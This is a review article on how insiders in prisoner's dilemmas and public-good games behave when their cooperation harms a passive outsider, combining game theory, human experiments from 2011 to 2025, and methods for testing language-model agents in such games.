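# Cooperation and harm to outsiders in language-model agents playing repeated games

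## The game, its players and the outsider

Two sellers who serve the same buyers can each win customers by undercutting the other. If neither does, both earn more and the buyers pay the difference. Economists call this collusion, meaning cooperation that benefits those involved at someone else's expense. In *Conspiracy against the Public*, Johnsen and Kvaløy (2018) give the example of lysine, an animal-feed additive. The five largest producers formed a cartel, and one member said on tape, "Our competitors are our friends. Our customers are the enemy." The cartel doubled the world price of lysine for several years and overcharged its customers by an estimated 140 million US dollars.

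The sellers in such a case are the insiders, who make the choices and gain when they cooperate with each other. The buyers are the outsider, a person or group that makes no choice in the game but loses when the insiders cooperate. Real buyers can walk away, but the simple model doesn't give them that option. A loss that the insiders' choices impose on the outsider is called a negative externality.

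Since 2023 researchers have put language models in the insiders' place. The questions are what these agents do when their cooperation harms an outsider, why they do it, and whether experiments with people predict their behaviour. Such experiments may not predict it even in games without an outsider. Across studies of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game of this kind, people cooperate in roughly 20 to 50 per cent of choices. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that none of twelve models fell within that range. Each either cooperated far more than people do or did not cooperate at all.

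### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets R, the reward. If both defect, each gets P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Most authors also require that 2R exceed T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

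The payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 became a baseline after Axelrod and Hamilton used them in 1981, according to *Direct reciprocity among humans* (Rossetti and Hilbe, 2023). For the sellers, cooperating means holding the price up and defecting means cutting it. With these values, a seller whose rival holds the price earns 3 by holding too and 5 by cutting. If the rival cuts, holding earns 0 and cutting earns 1. Cutting earns more either way, so two players who consider only their own payoffs both defect and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

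Repetition can change this, but a lot depends on how the game ends. If both players know they will play exactly ten rounds, neither has a selfish reason to cooperate in the tenth, because nothing follows it. That leaves no selfish reason to cooperate in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People mostly don't play this way. Rossetti and Hilbe report that in longer games of known length, people keep cooperating until three or four rounds before the end.

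To run a game without a known last round, experimenters end it at random. After each round, another follows with a fixed probability δ, called the continuation probability. The game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is two rounds if δ is 0.5 and four if it is 0.75. Economists still call it "infinitely repeated" because the chance of stopping affects a player's calculation exactly as a discount on future payoffs would in an endless game.

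A strategy for a repeated game is a plan for what to do after every possible history of play. The most relevant strategies here are forms of conditional cooperation, in which a player cooperates to the degree that she expects or sees the other player cooperate. Tit-for-tat opens with cooperation and then copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger also opens with cooperation but defects forever once the other player defects. These two strategies and constant defection seem to account for most human play in games without a known end.

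### When cooperation pays

Suppose that one seller follows grim trigger and the other knows it. If the other cooperates throughout, she earns R in every round that takes place. Weighting each round by the chance that the game reaches it gives

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

If she defects at once, she earns T in this round and P in every later one:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when the upper sum is no smaller than the lower one. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives the condition

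δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the example's numbers, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Grim trigger is the harshest punishment available, so below 0.5 no other strategy can keep two self-interested players in steady mutual cooperation either.

Above 0.5, cooperation can last but is not guaranteed, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium. Neither gains by changing alone. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from fifteen papers with 2,415 participants, who played several successive repeated games with changing partners. By the seventh game, 49 per cent of participants opened with cooperation where the condition for lasting cooperation held, compared with 14 per cent where it failed. Meeting the condition therefore predicts more cooperation, but not that most people will cooperate. Among the parameter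 settings that met it, some produced very high cooperation and others hardly any.

Part of the explanation is the payoff S, which does not appear in the condition. The derivation assumed that the other player follows grim trigger for certain. A player who is unsure must also consider what she loses by cooperating alone. In the example, with δ at 0.6, grim trigger beats constant defection only if she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other player also follows grim trigger. With δ at 0.75, a 20% chance is enough. Dal Bó and Fréchette find high cooperation only in games where cooperating makes sense even for a player with considerable doubts about her partner.

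### Adding the outsider

The outsider is a buyer, who makes no choices. She has 5 points in each round and loses h of them if both sellers cooperate. The table shows the payoffs when h is 2, and the total when h is 5.

| Outcome | Insiders | Outsider (h = 2) | Total (h = 2) | Total (h = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| One defects | 5 and 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | 5 | 7 | 7 |

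Insiders who care only about their own points will ignore the extra column, so the threshold stays at 0.5. If an insider counts part of the buyer's loss as her own, with a weight w of 0.5, mutual cooperation is worth only 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 to her. The other payoffs stay the same because the buyer loses nothing in those outcomes. The threshold therefore rises to (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. When δ is 0.75, she must be certain that her partner will cooperate, whereas an insider who ignores the buyer's loss needs only a one-in-five chance.

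For any weight w and loss h, the threshold in this example is (2 + wh)/4. When wh reaches 2, mutual cooperation is worth 1 to the insider, the same as mutual defection, and the threshold reaches 1. Her concern for the outsider then leaves her no reason to cooperate, however long the game is likely to last.

When the weight lowers R to 2, it also breaks the requirement that 2R exceed T + S. Two insiders who take turns defecting then average about 2.5 points each per round over a long game, while the buyer keeps all her points. So an agent that alternates in such a game may be sparing the outsider rather than acting out of confusion.

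"Cooperative" describes only how the insiders treat each other, not whether the group as a whole benefits. Mutual cooperation leaves the three with a total of 11 − h points and mutual defection leaves them with 7, so cooperation is worse for the group when h exceeds 4. Adding points this way assumes that a point is worth the same to a seller as to a buyer, which gives the sellers' points too much weight if the buyers are poor.

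An insider's concern for the outsider also doesn't always lead her to choose the higher total. With h = 2 and a weight of 1, she refuses to cooperate, although cooperation would give the three players 9 points instead of 7, because she counts the outsider's full loss but ignores her partner's gain. With h = 5 and a weight of 0.3, the threshold is 0.875, and two such insiders can keep cooperating in a long enough game, although this lowers the group's total by a point every round.

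Johnsen and Kvaløy built a game of this kind for 120 students at the University of Stavanger, with T = 50, R = 40, P = 25, S = 12 and δ = 0.75. For half of the students, every defection also sent 25 units to the student organisation, which stood in for the public. Counting these transfers, mutual cooperation produced 80 units, a lone defection 87 and mutual defection 100, so mutual cooperation gave the three parties the lowest combined payoff. For a student who cared nothing for the organisation, the threshold was 0.4, well below δ. If she valued each unit sent to the organisation at only a fifth of a unit of her own, defecting against a cooperator would be worth 55 to her and mutual defection 35. The threshold would then rise to (55 − 40)/(55 − 35) = 0.75, equal to δ.

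That calculation suggests that an outsider's loss makes insiders cooperate less. Johnsen and Kvaløy offer a rival idea, taken from the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Klaus Schmidt, that you may come to care more about a partner who cooperates when you did not expect it, perhaps because cooperating harms a third party. Suppose the insider in the worked example, who gives the buyer's loss a weight of 0.5, comes to give her partner's payoff the same weight. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3 + 1.5 − 1 = 3.5 to her and mutual defection 1.5, while defecting against a cooperator is still worth 5. The threshold falls to 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43, which is lower than it was without an outsider. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is stronger, and models of guilt and inequity aversion, in which the weights depend on expectations or on who is ahead, allow an even wider range of predictions.

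### How a language model plays

An experimenter has to describe the whole game to a language model in text. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) prints its prompt in full, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt describes an interaction with one other agent over several rounds, with no outsider. In each round, both agents choose L or R without knowing the other's choice. The prompt also lists the points for each combination, states that the model's final reward is the sum of its points, and reports what both agents chose and earned in the previous round. It ends with an instruction to answer with one letter and no explanation. L stands for cooperation, but the researchers left the game's usual vocabulary out of the prompt, presumably so that the model would not simply repeat what it had learned about prisoner's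 dilemmas in training.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software draws one, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw may stray from the most probable option. Pal and colleagues set it to zero for four of their five models, which should make the answers nearly constant. They ran the fifth, GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, so it wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered. Answers still varied somewhat. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, opened with cooperation in 41 of 50 trials. Researchers therefore repeat the same question many times and report how often each answer appears. Pal and colleagues asked 50 times for the opening move and 50 times for the move after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

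This method recovers an agent's strategy, while ordinary play would show only the moves that the strategy happened to produce. Two agents that always cooperate never reveal how they would respond to a defection, so their moves don't show whether they follow tit-for-tat, follow grim trigger or cooperate unconditionally. The drawback is that the model is given a history it did not produce. It may read that it defected in the last round when, left to itself, it might never have defected. Pal and colleagues also let the models play ten-round games against each other, adding the full history so far to the prompt before each move. This is closer to how human participants play and how a deployed agent would act.

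Human participants also play for money. Those in Stavanger earned 55 euros on average, and their defections sent real funds to a real organisation. A language model keeps none of its points, so it neither gains nor loses anything when it takes points or gives them up for an outsider. An experiment with language models therefore measures how they tend to choose when text describes gains and losses. That is worth knowing, because an agent setting real prices would also be working from text, but it doesn't show how much someone will pay to avoid harming a third party.

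Models and human participants also differ in experience. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate, for one set of payoffs, that raising δ from about 0.1 to about 0.9 increases opening cooperation by about 13 percentage points in people's first repeated game and by 61 points in their fifteenth. The fifty calls to a model carry nothing over from one to the next unless the experimenter writes earlier games into the prompt, so each call is comparable to a person's first game. Comparing these calls with experienced human participants may therefore mislead even when payoffs and continuation probability match.

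### Harm in the prompt and harm left to inference

An experimenter can state the outsider's loss in the prompt or leave the agent to work it out. One of the prompts in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) gives the model the option to "Remove 30 points from the counterpart" by giving up 1 point for every 5 removed. That prompt states the loss explicitly, though it falls on the other player rather than an outsider. In the worked example, the experimenter would add a sentence saying that a third person holds 5 points and loses 2 whenever both players choose L.

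Johnsen and Kvaløy also told their students the consequence explicitly, but described it as a gift that came with defection rather than a loss that came with cooperation. This is a choice of framing, which means the wording used to describe a game when the payoffs stay the same.

In the other kind of experiment, the agent is a seller who sees its costs, past prices and past profits. The text does not present buyers as people who can lose, so the agent has to infer that high prices harm the people who pay them. Many laboratory markets with human participants have had the same form. Johnsen and Kvaløy observe that the public is usually only implied in these markets, and that they know of none in which collusion caused a third party an actual loss.

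If the prompt doesn't mention the buyers' loss, an agent that keeps prices high may have missed the harm, or may have recognised it and given it no weight, and the prices don't show which. Stating the loss in the prompt removes that ambiguity, but a sentence about a victim stands out in a short list of rules, and a model may take it as a hint about the answer the experimenter wants. It would help to run the same payoffs with and without the sentence, and to ask the agent in a separate call who loses when both sellers keep prices high.

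## Human experiments on harm and guilt, 2011 to 2014

Theory does not settle whether an outsider's loss makes insiders cooperate less or more. Researchers tested this between 2011 and 2014 with prisoner's dilemmas that lasted a single round. The grim-trigger condition does not apply to these games because there is no later round in which to punish a defector. Any cooperation, and any change in it when an outsider is present, must therefore come from confusion or from motives other than an insider's own payoff.

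### Four versions of one prisoner's dilemma

*Not ‘Just the two of us’* (van der Iest, Dijkstra and Stokman, 2011) reports an experiment that used the same payoffs as the worked example, 5, 3, 1 and 0. Its four versions of the game were identical for the two insiders and differed only in what happened to a third person, who made no choice. The instructions called the moves Option 1 and Option 2 so that words like "cooperation" would not influence participants.

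| Version | Third person receives if both, one or neither cooperate | Cooperation, study 1 | Cooperation, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no third person | 30.2% | 35.6% |
| Neutral | 2, 2, 2 | 38.6% | 36.1% |
| Harm | 0, 2, 5 | 18.2% | 26.7% |
| Benefit | 5, 2, 0 | 28.9% | 33.3% |

In the first study, 176 students at the University of South Carolina each played one version of the game for real money. None of the versions with a third person differed significantly from the standard game, and the researchers rejected their main hypothesis, that effects on third parties change what insiders do.

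That null result is weak. With about 44 students per version, the 12-point gap between the standard and harm versions has a margin of error of roughly 18 points, so the data are consistent with both no fall and a fall of 30 points. The standard game also has no third person, so it differs from the harm version in two ways. The neutral version is a better comparison. The gap between it and the harm version is 20 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 3 per cent of the time.

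Even this comparison doesn't isolate a reluctance to cause losses, because the third person never lost money and only gained less. Mutual defection also paid her 5 dollars in the harm version and 2 in the neutral one, so some insiders may have defected to give her money.

In the second study, 124 students at the University of Groningen played all four versions for imaginary points. The researchers analysed only the 73 who had answered every question about the rules correctly. The four versions ranked in the same order by cooperation rate as in the first study, and again they did not differ significantly overall.

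This time van der Iest and colleagues also measured social value orientation, a person's general preference for how to divide points between herself and someone else. Each student made nine choices among three splits, such as 480 points for herself and 80 for the other (competitive), 540 and 280 (individualistic), or 480 each (prosocial). Compared with the standard game, students who chose more prosocially raised their cooperation more when it helped the third person, and those who chose more competitively cut theirs more when it hurt her. The researchers concluded that third parties affect individuals in ways the average doesn't show.

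The result for competitive students should be treated with caution, because students made only 0.7 competitive choices out of nine on average. The result for prosocial students depends on which versions are compared, since they did cooperate less in the harm version than in the neutral one. Competitive people like to be ahead of others, so it is also odd that they would do a third person a favour. A possible reason, from the researchers' discussion of the first study, is that a third person who gains from defection gives an insider an excuse for the move that pays her more anyway.

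### Groups that fund a project at others' expense

Other experiments replaced the two insiders with a group and a common fund. In a public good game, each member decides how many of her tokens to contribute to the fund. She earns less from a token she contributes than from one she keeps, but each contribution raises the group's total. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma with more players and more than two options for each player.

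Engel and Rockenbach (2011), in *We Are Not Alone*, had four insiders play such a game repeatedly in the presence of three passive outsiders. They varied how much the outsiders had at the start and whether contributions helped them, harmed them or had no effect on them. In a chapter of her dissertation, *Impartial Decision Makers and other Third Parties in Moral and Social Dilemmas* (2014), written with Engel, Zhurakhovska reports that insiders did not contribute less when this harmed the outsiders or more when it helped them. She and Engel write that the results are consistent with insiders wanting to widen the gap between themselves and the outsiders.

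Blanco, Haller and Walker, in *Provision of Public Goods*, emphasise a different result from the same experiment. They report that the presence of outsiders significantly lowered contributions when insiders risked ending up with less than the outsiders. Both accounts can be right if one compares harmed outsiders with unaffected ones and the other compares groups that have outsiders with groups that have none. Either way, insiders seem to have cared more about their standing relative to the outsiders than about the harm. The project also created more than it destroyed in every version, so an insider who cared about everyone's combined payoff had a reason to contribute even when outsiders lost.

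In *Those Outsiders* (Delaney and Jacobson, 2013), four insiders each received 20 tokens in each of eight rounds. A token paid its owner 2 cents if she kept it, or paid each of the four insiders 1 cent if she contributed it. Contributing a token therefore earned the insiders 4 cents instead of 2, but each of two outsiders lost 3 cents. Together, the six people ended up 4 cents worse off than if she had kept it.

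The size of the effect depended on who the outsiders were. Contributions fell by half when the outsiders were participants in the same room, but did not fall when they sat in a separate room and made no decisions. The losses per token were the same, so insiders concerned about the total payoff would have shown the same restraint in both cases. Inequity aversion predicts a difference only if insiders guessed that the two kinds of outsider started with different amounts of money.

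Delaney and Jacobson attribute the difference to contact, but the outsiders in the same room also belonged to deciding groups of their own. Participants there could be harmed by one group's project while funding another. This may have taught them what the losses felt like or made them hope that restraint would spread. The experiment doesn't separate these possible effects from the effect of contact.

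Restraint was also weaker when insiders could trade favours. In some treatments, insiders took turns earning 3 cents from each contributed token, which gave the insider whose turn it was a reason to contribute everything and to remember who had helped her. The other insiders reduced their contributions only slightly to spare outsiders in the same room, and again not at all to spare those elsewhere. Two decades earlier, Schwartz-Shea and Simmons had similarly found that players in a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation took money from a charity cooperated more when they could talk to each other and when they thought the charity less deserving.

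### One preprint, two results

Engel and Zhurakhovska reported opposite results in two versions of a preprint with the same number. In the February 2012 version, they called harm a "lubricant" of cooperation and found no reluctance to harm the outsider. In the August 2014 revision, *Conditional Cooperation With Negative Externalities* (Engel and Zhurakhovska, 2012), they reported that harm to outsiders significantly reduces conditional cooperation and that only guilt aversion can explain this. The journal article, *Conditional cooperation with negative externalities* (Engel and Zhurakhovska, 2014), has the same abstract as the revision. A citation of the preprint number alone could therefore refer to either result.

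The most likely reason for the reversal is new data. Zhurakhovska's dissertation describes an experiment she and Engel ran at the University of Bonn in February 2014, two years after the first text. The experiment's game and main result match Blanco and colleagues' summary of the journal article, although this doesn't prove that the article uses the same participants.

The Bonn experiment had 258 participants, of whom 188 were insiders. The insiders played one round with payoffs in euros of T = 10, R = 5, P = 2.45 and S = 0. A baseline group played without an outsider. In three other groups, a passive outsider lost 0.30, 2.10 or 4.80 euros if at least one insider cooperated. Everyone received 10 euros for taking part, which covered the outsider's loss.

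A single cooperator is enough to cause harm because the experimenters had a market in mind. If one seller keeps the price high and the other undercuts it by a cent, buyers still pay nearly the full cartel price. The instructions did not mention markets because participants know that collusion is illegal and might have responded to the law.

After that round, the experimenters formed new groups and had them play a second game in which the outsider lost money only if both insiders cooperated, as in the worked example. Nobody learned any results until the end.

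An insider might cooperate less because she wants to spare the outsider, or because she expects her partner to cooperate less and doesn't want to be exploited. To tell these reasons apart, the experimenters asked each insider after each game to guess how many insiders in her session had cooperated. An exact guess earned 2 euros and a guess within two of the true number earned 1 euro. They could then compare the choices of insiders who had the same expectations.

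| Outsider's loss (euros) | Cooperated, one cooperator causes harm | Expected share of cooperators in that game | Cooperated, harm only if both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outsider | 50% | 50% | – |
| 0.30 | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| 2.10 | 20% | 41% | 23% |
| 4.80 | 12.5% | 44% | 4% |

The dissertation does not report insiders' average expectations, but they can be calculated from its regressions, which estimate the effect of harm with and without controlling for expectations. Cooperation fell steeply as the harm grew, while expectations hardly changed. With a loss of 4.80 euros, insiders expected 44 per cent of the others to cooperate, but only 12.5 per cent did. Cooperation was 37.5 percentage points lower than in the baseline, and still 32 points lower after controlling for expectations. Pessimism about the partner therefore accounts for only about 5 points of the fall.

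No group played with an outsider who lost nothing, so a comparison with the baseline mixes the effect of the harm with the effect of having an outsider. Comparing the smallest and largest losses avoids this problem, and that difference is also significant. The right-hand column of the table comes from people who had already played the other game, and Zhurakhovska treats it only as a check because the order of the games may have affected the results.

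In this experiment, each insider made one choice and guessed her partner's, and the researchers used the guess to infer how far her choice depended on her partner. A more direct way to measure conditional cooperation is to ask each player for two choices, one in case the partner cooperates and one in case the partner defects, and then apply the one that matches the partner's actual choice. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr made a version of this method standard in public good games. It doesn't rely on players' guesses, but a player may respond less emotionally to a hypothetical question than to an actual partner.

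The later abstract reports a fall in conditional cooperation, so the measure may have changed along with the data. A change of measure is not needed to explain the new sign, though, because cooperation in the Bonn data falls before any adjustment for expectations. The explanation also changed. The dissertation chapter says only that insiders want to spare the outsider and never mentions guilt. The revised preprint and the article arrive at guilt by ruling out inequity aversion, reciprocity and efficiency seeking.

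### What each motive predicts

In the worked example with a loss of 2, an insider who knows her partner will cooperate earns 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so she cooperates only if some other motive is worth at least 2 points to her.

**Inequity aversion.** In the model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, a player dislikes gaps between her own payoff and those of others. With three players, an insider who earns x has the utility

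U = x − (α/2) × (sum of the amounts by which others are ahead of her) − (β/2) × (sum of the amounts by which she is ahead of others).

The model assumes that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead (β ≤ α) and that β is below 1.

If the outsider starts with 5 points, mutual cooperation leaves all three players with 3. Their payoffs are equal, so cooperating is worth 3 to the insider. If she defects, she gets 5, her partner gets 0 and the outsider has 5, which is worth 5 − 2.5β to her. She cooperates if β is at least 0.8.

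Suppose the same outsider loses nothing. She stays at 5, ahead of the cooperating insiders, so cooperating is worth only 3 − α. The condition becomes β ≥ 0.8 + 0.4α, which no values allowed by the model can meet. Cooperation is therefore more attractive when it harms this outsider, because the harm brings her down to the insiders' level.

An outsider who starts with 3 points ends with 1 if both insiders cooperate. Cooperating is then worth 3 − β and defecting 5 − 3.5β, so β must again be at least 0.8. Without the harm, a β of 0.57 would be enough, so aversion to inequity with this outsider discourages cooperation.

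**Guilt.** The economists Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg define guilt by reference to expectations. A player feels guilty when someone ends up with less than she expected, to the extent that the player could have prevented it:

U = x − θ × (the others' shortfalls from what they expected, minus the part she could not have prevented).

Let q be the probability the outsider assigned to both insiders cooperating. She expected to lose 2q but loses 2, so her shortfall is 2(1 − q), regardless of what she started with. The insider cannot see q, so she has to estimate it, and her estimate is a belief about the outsider's belief.

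The insider can also feel guilt toward the partner, who expected 3 if she was sure of cooperation and gets 0 after a defection. Cooperating is therefore worth 3 − 2θ(1 − q) to the insider and defecting is worth 5 − 3θ, so the insider cooperates if θ(1 + 2q) is at least 2. Without an outsider, θ must be at least 0.67. With an outsider, it must be at least 2 if she expected no loss (q = 0), 1 if she thought the loss as likely as not (q = 0.5), and 0.67 if she was certain of it (q = 1), because the insider then feels no guilt toward her.

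Everyday guilt doesn't depend so heavily on what the victim expected. A simpler definition subtracts θ from the insider's utility for each point the outsider loses. θ is the same as the weight w in the worked example. Engel and Zhurakhovska's abstract is closer to this definition, because it refers to insiders who inflict harm and profit "at the expense of the outsider" and doesn't mention the outsider's expectations.

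**Reciprocity.** An insider may want to return kindness with kindness. A common way to write this is

U = x + ρ × (partner's kindness) × (own kindness),

where the kindness of a choice is what it gives the other person, minus the midpoint between the most and the least that she could have received. A cooperator can expect 3 from a partner who cooperates and 0 from one who defects, so cooperating has a kindness of 1.5 and defecting of −1.5. The insider compares 3 + 2.25ρ with 5 − 2.25ρ and cooperates if ρ is at least 0.44. The outsider makes no choice and has no kindness to return, so her loss doesn't enter.

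**Efficiency.** An insider who cares about the total for all three players has the utility

U = (1 − λ)x + λ × (total).

If the outsider starts with 5 and loses nothing, the total is 11 when both insiders cooperate and 10 when one defects, and an insider cooperates if λ, her weight on efficiency, is at least 0.67. If the outsider loses 2 when both cooperate, that total falls to 9. Defecting then increases both the insider's own payoff and the total, so she defects whatever her weight on efficiency. The outsider's starting amount adds equally to every total, so it doesn't affect her choice.

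| Weight needed to cooperate with a cooperator | Outsider starts with 5, no loss | Starts with 5, loses 2 | Starts with 3, no loss | Starts with 3, loses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion (β) | impossible | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.8 |
| Guilt (θ), outsider expected no loss | 0.67 | 2 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Reciprocity (ρ) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Efficiency (λ) | 0.67 | impossible | 0.67 | impossible |

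Separating inequity aversion from guilt therefore requires an outsider who starts out richer than the insiders. If harm to that outsider still reduces cooperation, inequity aversion cannot be the cause. Guilt and concern for efficiency affect cooperation in the same direction in both halves of the table. Separating them requires a game in which the harm leaves the total payoff unchanged, for example because another passive person receives what the outsider loses.

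### Whether only guilt remains

An argument by elimination works if each rejected motive conflicts with the data and the list of motives is complete. Even the first condition is hard to meet with the Bonn payoffs. The outsider began level with the insiders and could only fall behind, and in that case inequity aversion and guilt make the same prediction. In the game where harm required two cooperators, an insider facing a cooperator needs a β of at least 0.68 to cooperate when the loss is 0.30 euros, and at least 0.98 when it is 4.80 euros. Inequity aversion thus predicts the fall in cooperation that the experimenters observed.

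A concern for efficiency also predicts less cooperation as the harm increases. In the game where one cooperator was enough to cause the harm, two insiders earned 10 euros between them if at least one cooperated and 4.90 if neither did. An insider who expects half of the others to cooperate gives up 3.73 euros on average by cooperating. Without an outsider, her cooperation raises the total by 2.55 euros on average, so she cooperates if λ, her weight on the total, is at least 0.59. If the outsider loses 4.80 euros, the total rises by only 0.15, and λ would have to be at least 0.96. Few people may care enough about the total for this to affect their choice.

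The case for ruling out the three motives is more convincing when the insider knows that her partner will cooperate. The partner's choice has then already caused the outsider's loss, and the insider cannot undo it. The total is the same whether she cooperates or defects. The loss also widens the gap between her and the outsider by the same amount either way, so its size does not affect the inequity comparison. Reciprocity does not depend on the outsider. If cooperation with a cooperating partner still declines as the harm grows, none of the three motives can explain the decline.

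Guilt as Battigalli and Dufwenberg define it cannot explain the result either, since their formula leaves out harm that the player could not have prevented. This weakens the conclusion. The remaining explanation would be discomfort at taking part in the harm or profiting from it, which fits Engel and Zhurakhovska's claim that guilt is strongest when insiders raise their own payoffs at the outsider's expense. People may well call this discomfort guilt, but a moral rule against joining in harm would have the same effect on choices, whatever the person felt and whatever the outsider expected.

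The list also omits the excuse that van der Iest and colleagues described. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defecting spares the outsider and also pays the insider more, so no insider in these games gave up money to protect anyone. Someone who wanted to defect but felt bound to her partner could do so with a clear conscience once an outsider was present. The Bonn expectations are at least compatible with this, since insiders thought that many others would go on cooperating, and most of them still chose the move that takes advantage of a cooperator. An experiment could separate concern from excuse by making insiders give up money to spare the outsider, because someone looking for an excuse to defect would then gain nothing by sparing the outsider.

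Measuring guilt directly would be better than inferring it from behavior that other motives don't explain. The Bonn experimenters asked insiders what other insiders would do, but the expectation-based theory of guilt depends on what insiders think the outsider expects. Researchers could ask insiders about that belief, or change it by telling them that the outsider already expects to lose. Telling them this should weaken guilt about expectations but not guilt about harm.

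A later study, *Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities* (2022), links the effect to guilt as an individual trait. It uses a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation may harm a passive third party, and reports that the harm particularly affects guilt-averse women, who cooperate less often. Men and women do not differ when there is no harm. This is more direct evidence for guilt than the elimination argument, although guilt-averse people may also differ in other ways, such as how strictly they follow rules.

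Both explanations are harder to reconcile with behavior in repeated games. When future rounds make cooperation profitable, an insider has less use for an excuse to defect, but concern for the outsider should still discourage her from cooperating. Johnsen and Kvaløy found instead that people in a repeated game cooperated more when cooperation hurt a third party.

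## Human experiments with repeated play and groups, 2018 to 2025

### Less cooperation at first, more with practice

Johnsen and Kvaløy compared 60 students whose defections benefited the student organisation with 60 who played the same repeated game without an outsider. They copied the version without an outsider from an earlier experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette. Each defection in the first group earned the organisation about a third of a euro. The instructions called the moves A and B, and told the first group that choosing B (defecting) contributed to a public good, meaning the organisation.

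Each student kept the same partner until a lottery ended the game, after 4.1 rounds on average and 24 at most. Experimenters call these rounds a match. After each match, the computer paired everyone in the room with someone new. Every student played at least 31 matches in about an hour, and the analysis covers the first 31.

| Share of choices that were cooperative | No outsider | Cooperation costs the organisation |
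|---|---|---|
| First round of the first match | 55% | 35% |
| All rounds of the first match | 44% | 23% |
| First rounds of all matches | 49% | 57% |
| All rounds of all matches | 37% | 48% |

The organisation's loss lowered cooperation at first and raised it later. After adjusting for gender, age, field of study and membership of the organisation, Johnsen and Kvaløy estimated the difference at 2 percentage points over the first ten matches, 16 over the next ten and 21 over the last eleven. Partners spent an average of 29 per cent of a match in sustained mutual cooperation, and this share was 11 percentage points higher when cooperating caused the organisation a loss.

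The paper's main claim is the later rise in cooperation, but the evidence for the early fall is firmer. The opening choices of the first match come from 120 people who had not yet interacted, and chance would produce a 20-point gap between the two conditions less than 5 per cent of the time. Later choices are not independent, because the twenty people in a session kept meeting each other and a few persistent defectors could lower cooperation throughout the session. The significance tests nevertheless treat each student as independent. There were only six sessions, three with the outsider and three without, so a rank test on the session averages could not reach the usual 5 per cent level even if every session with the outsider had shown more cooperation than every session without one.

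The sessions don't seem to have divided neatly by condition. Average earnings rise with cooperation, and the session totals in the paper imply about 29, 30 and 33 units per round without the outsider and 30, 33 and 35 with it. The increase with the outsider may be real, but it needs a replication with more sessions.

### Concern for outcomes or ties between insiders

Johnsen and Kvaløy compare the predictions of several theories. Concern for outcomes should reduce collusion when it harms the public, while simple reciprocity should leave it unchanged. Research on social ties and rivalry between groups suggests that insiders may cooperate more when outsiders would gain from a breakdown in their cooperation.

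Malmendier and Schmidt's idea about unexpected cooperation is similar. In their model, an insider's utility is

U = own payoff + α × partner's payoff,

where α, the weight she gives her partner, depends on what she expected. It rises if his choice leaves her better off than the choice she expected, and falls if it leaves her worse off. A student who expects her partner to defect for the organisation's sake responds more strongly to his cooperation than a student in the game without the organisation, who had more reason to expect it.

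The model therefore predicts less cooperation at first and more later, which matches what the students did. Neither concern for outcomes alone nor simple reciprocity can explain the rise. But the match is weaker evidence for the model than it seems because, as Johnsen and Kvaløy note, a repeated game has many equilibria and it is easy to construct one with this pattern. They also report no measure of what students expected their partners to do, although the explanation depends on those expectations.

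Two details fit the model badly. First, the gap between the groups was widest in the last eleven matches, when about 60 per cent of opening moves were cooperative and cooperation should no longer have surprised anyone. Second, the model concerns a tie to a particular partner, but in those same matches students whose cooperation cost the organisation were 16 percentage points more likely to cooperate on the opening move with a new partner, who had done nothing for them yet. They may have expected a tie to form, but the model would need that as an extra assumption.

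Another possible explanation is that defection became ambiguous. A student whose partner defected could attribute the choice to generosity toward the organisation rather than greed, and so be slower to retaliate, which would help cooperation recover after a defection. This is conjecture, but comparing how the two groups responded to defections would test it.

Johnsen and Kvaløy collected a direct measure of concern for the organisation. After the last match, each student chose between 40 units for herself and 25 for herself plus 25 for the organisation. The results section doesn't report these choices. They also would not detect weaker concern, because a student gives up the 15 units only if she values a unit for the organisation at least 0.6 times as much as one for herself, whereas a weight of 0.2 was already enough to raise the threshold for cooperation to δ.

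Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues (2018) tested more directly whether rivalry strengthens cooperation within a group. In *Parochial Cooperation in Nested Intergroup Dilemmas Is Reduced When It Harms Out-Groups*, they randomly assigned students in Amsterdam to teams of four and paired each team with another. Each student had ten tokens to keep, invest in their own team or invest in a pool for both teams. For half of the students, investing in their own team also took money from the other team.

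| Use of one token | Investor gets | Each teammate gets | Each member of the other team gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | €1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Own team, harmless version | €0.50 | €0.50 | 0 |
| Own team, harmful version | €0.50 | €0.50 | −€0.25 |
| Both teams | €0.25 | €0.25 | €0.25 |

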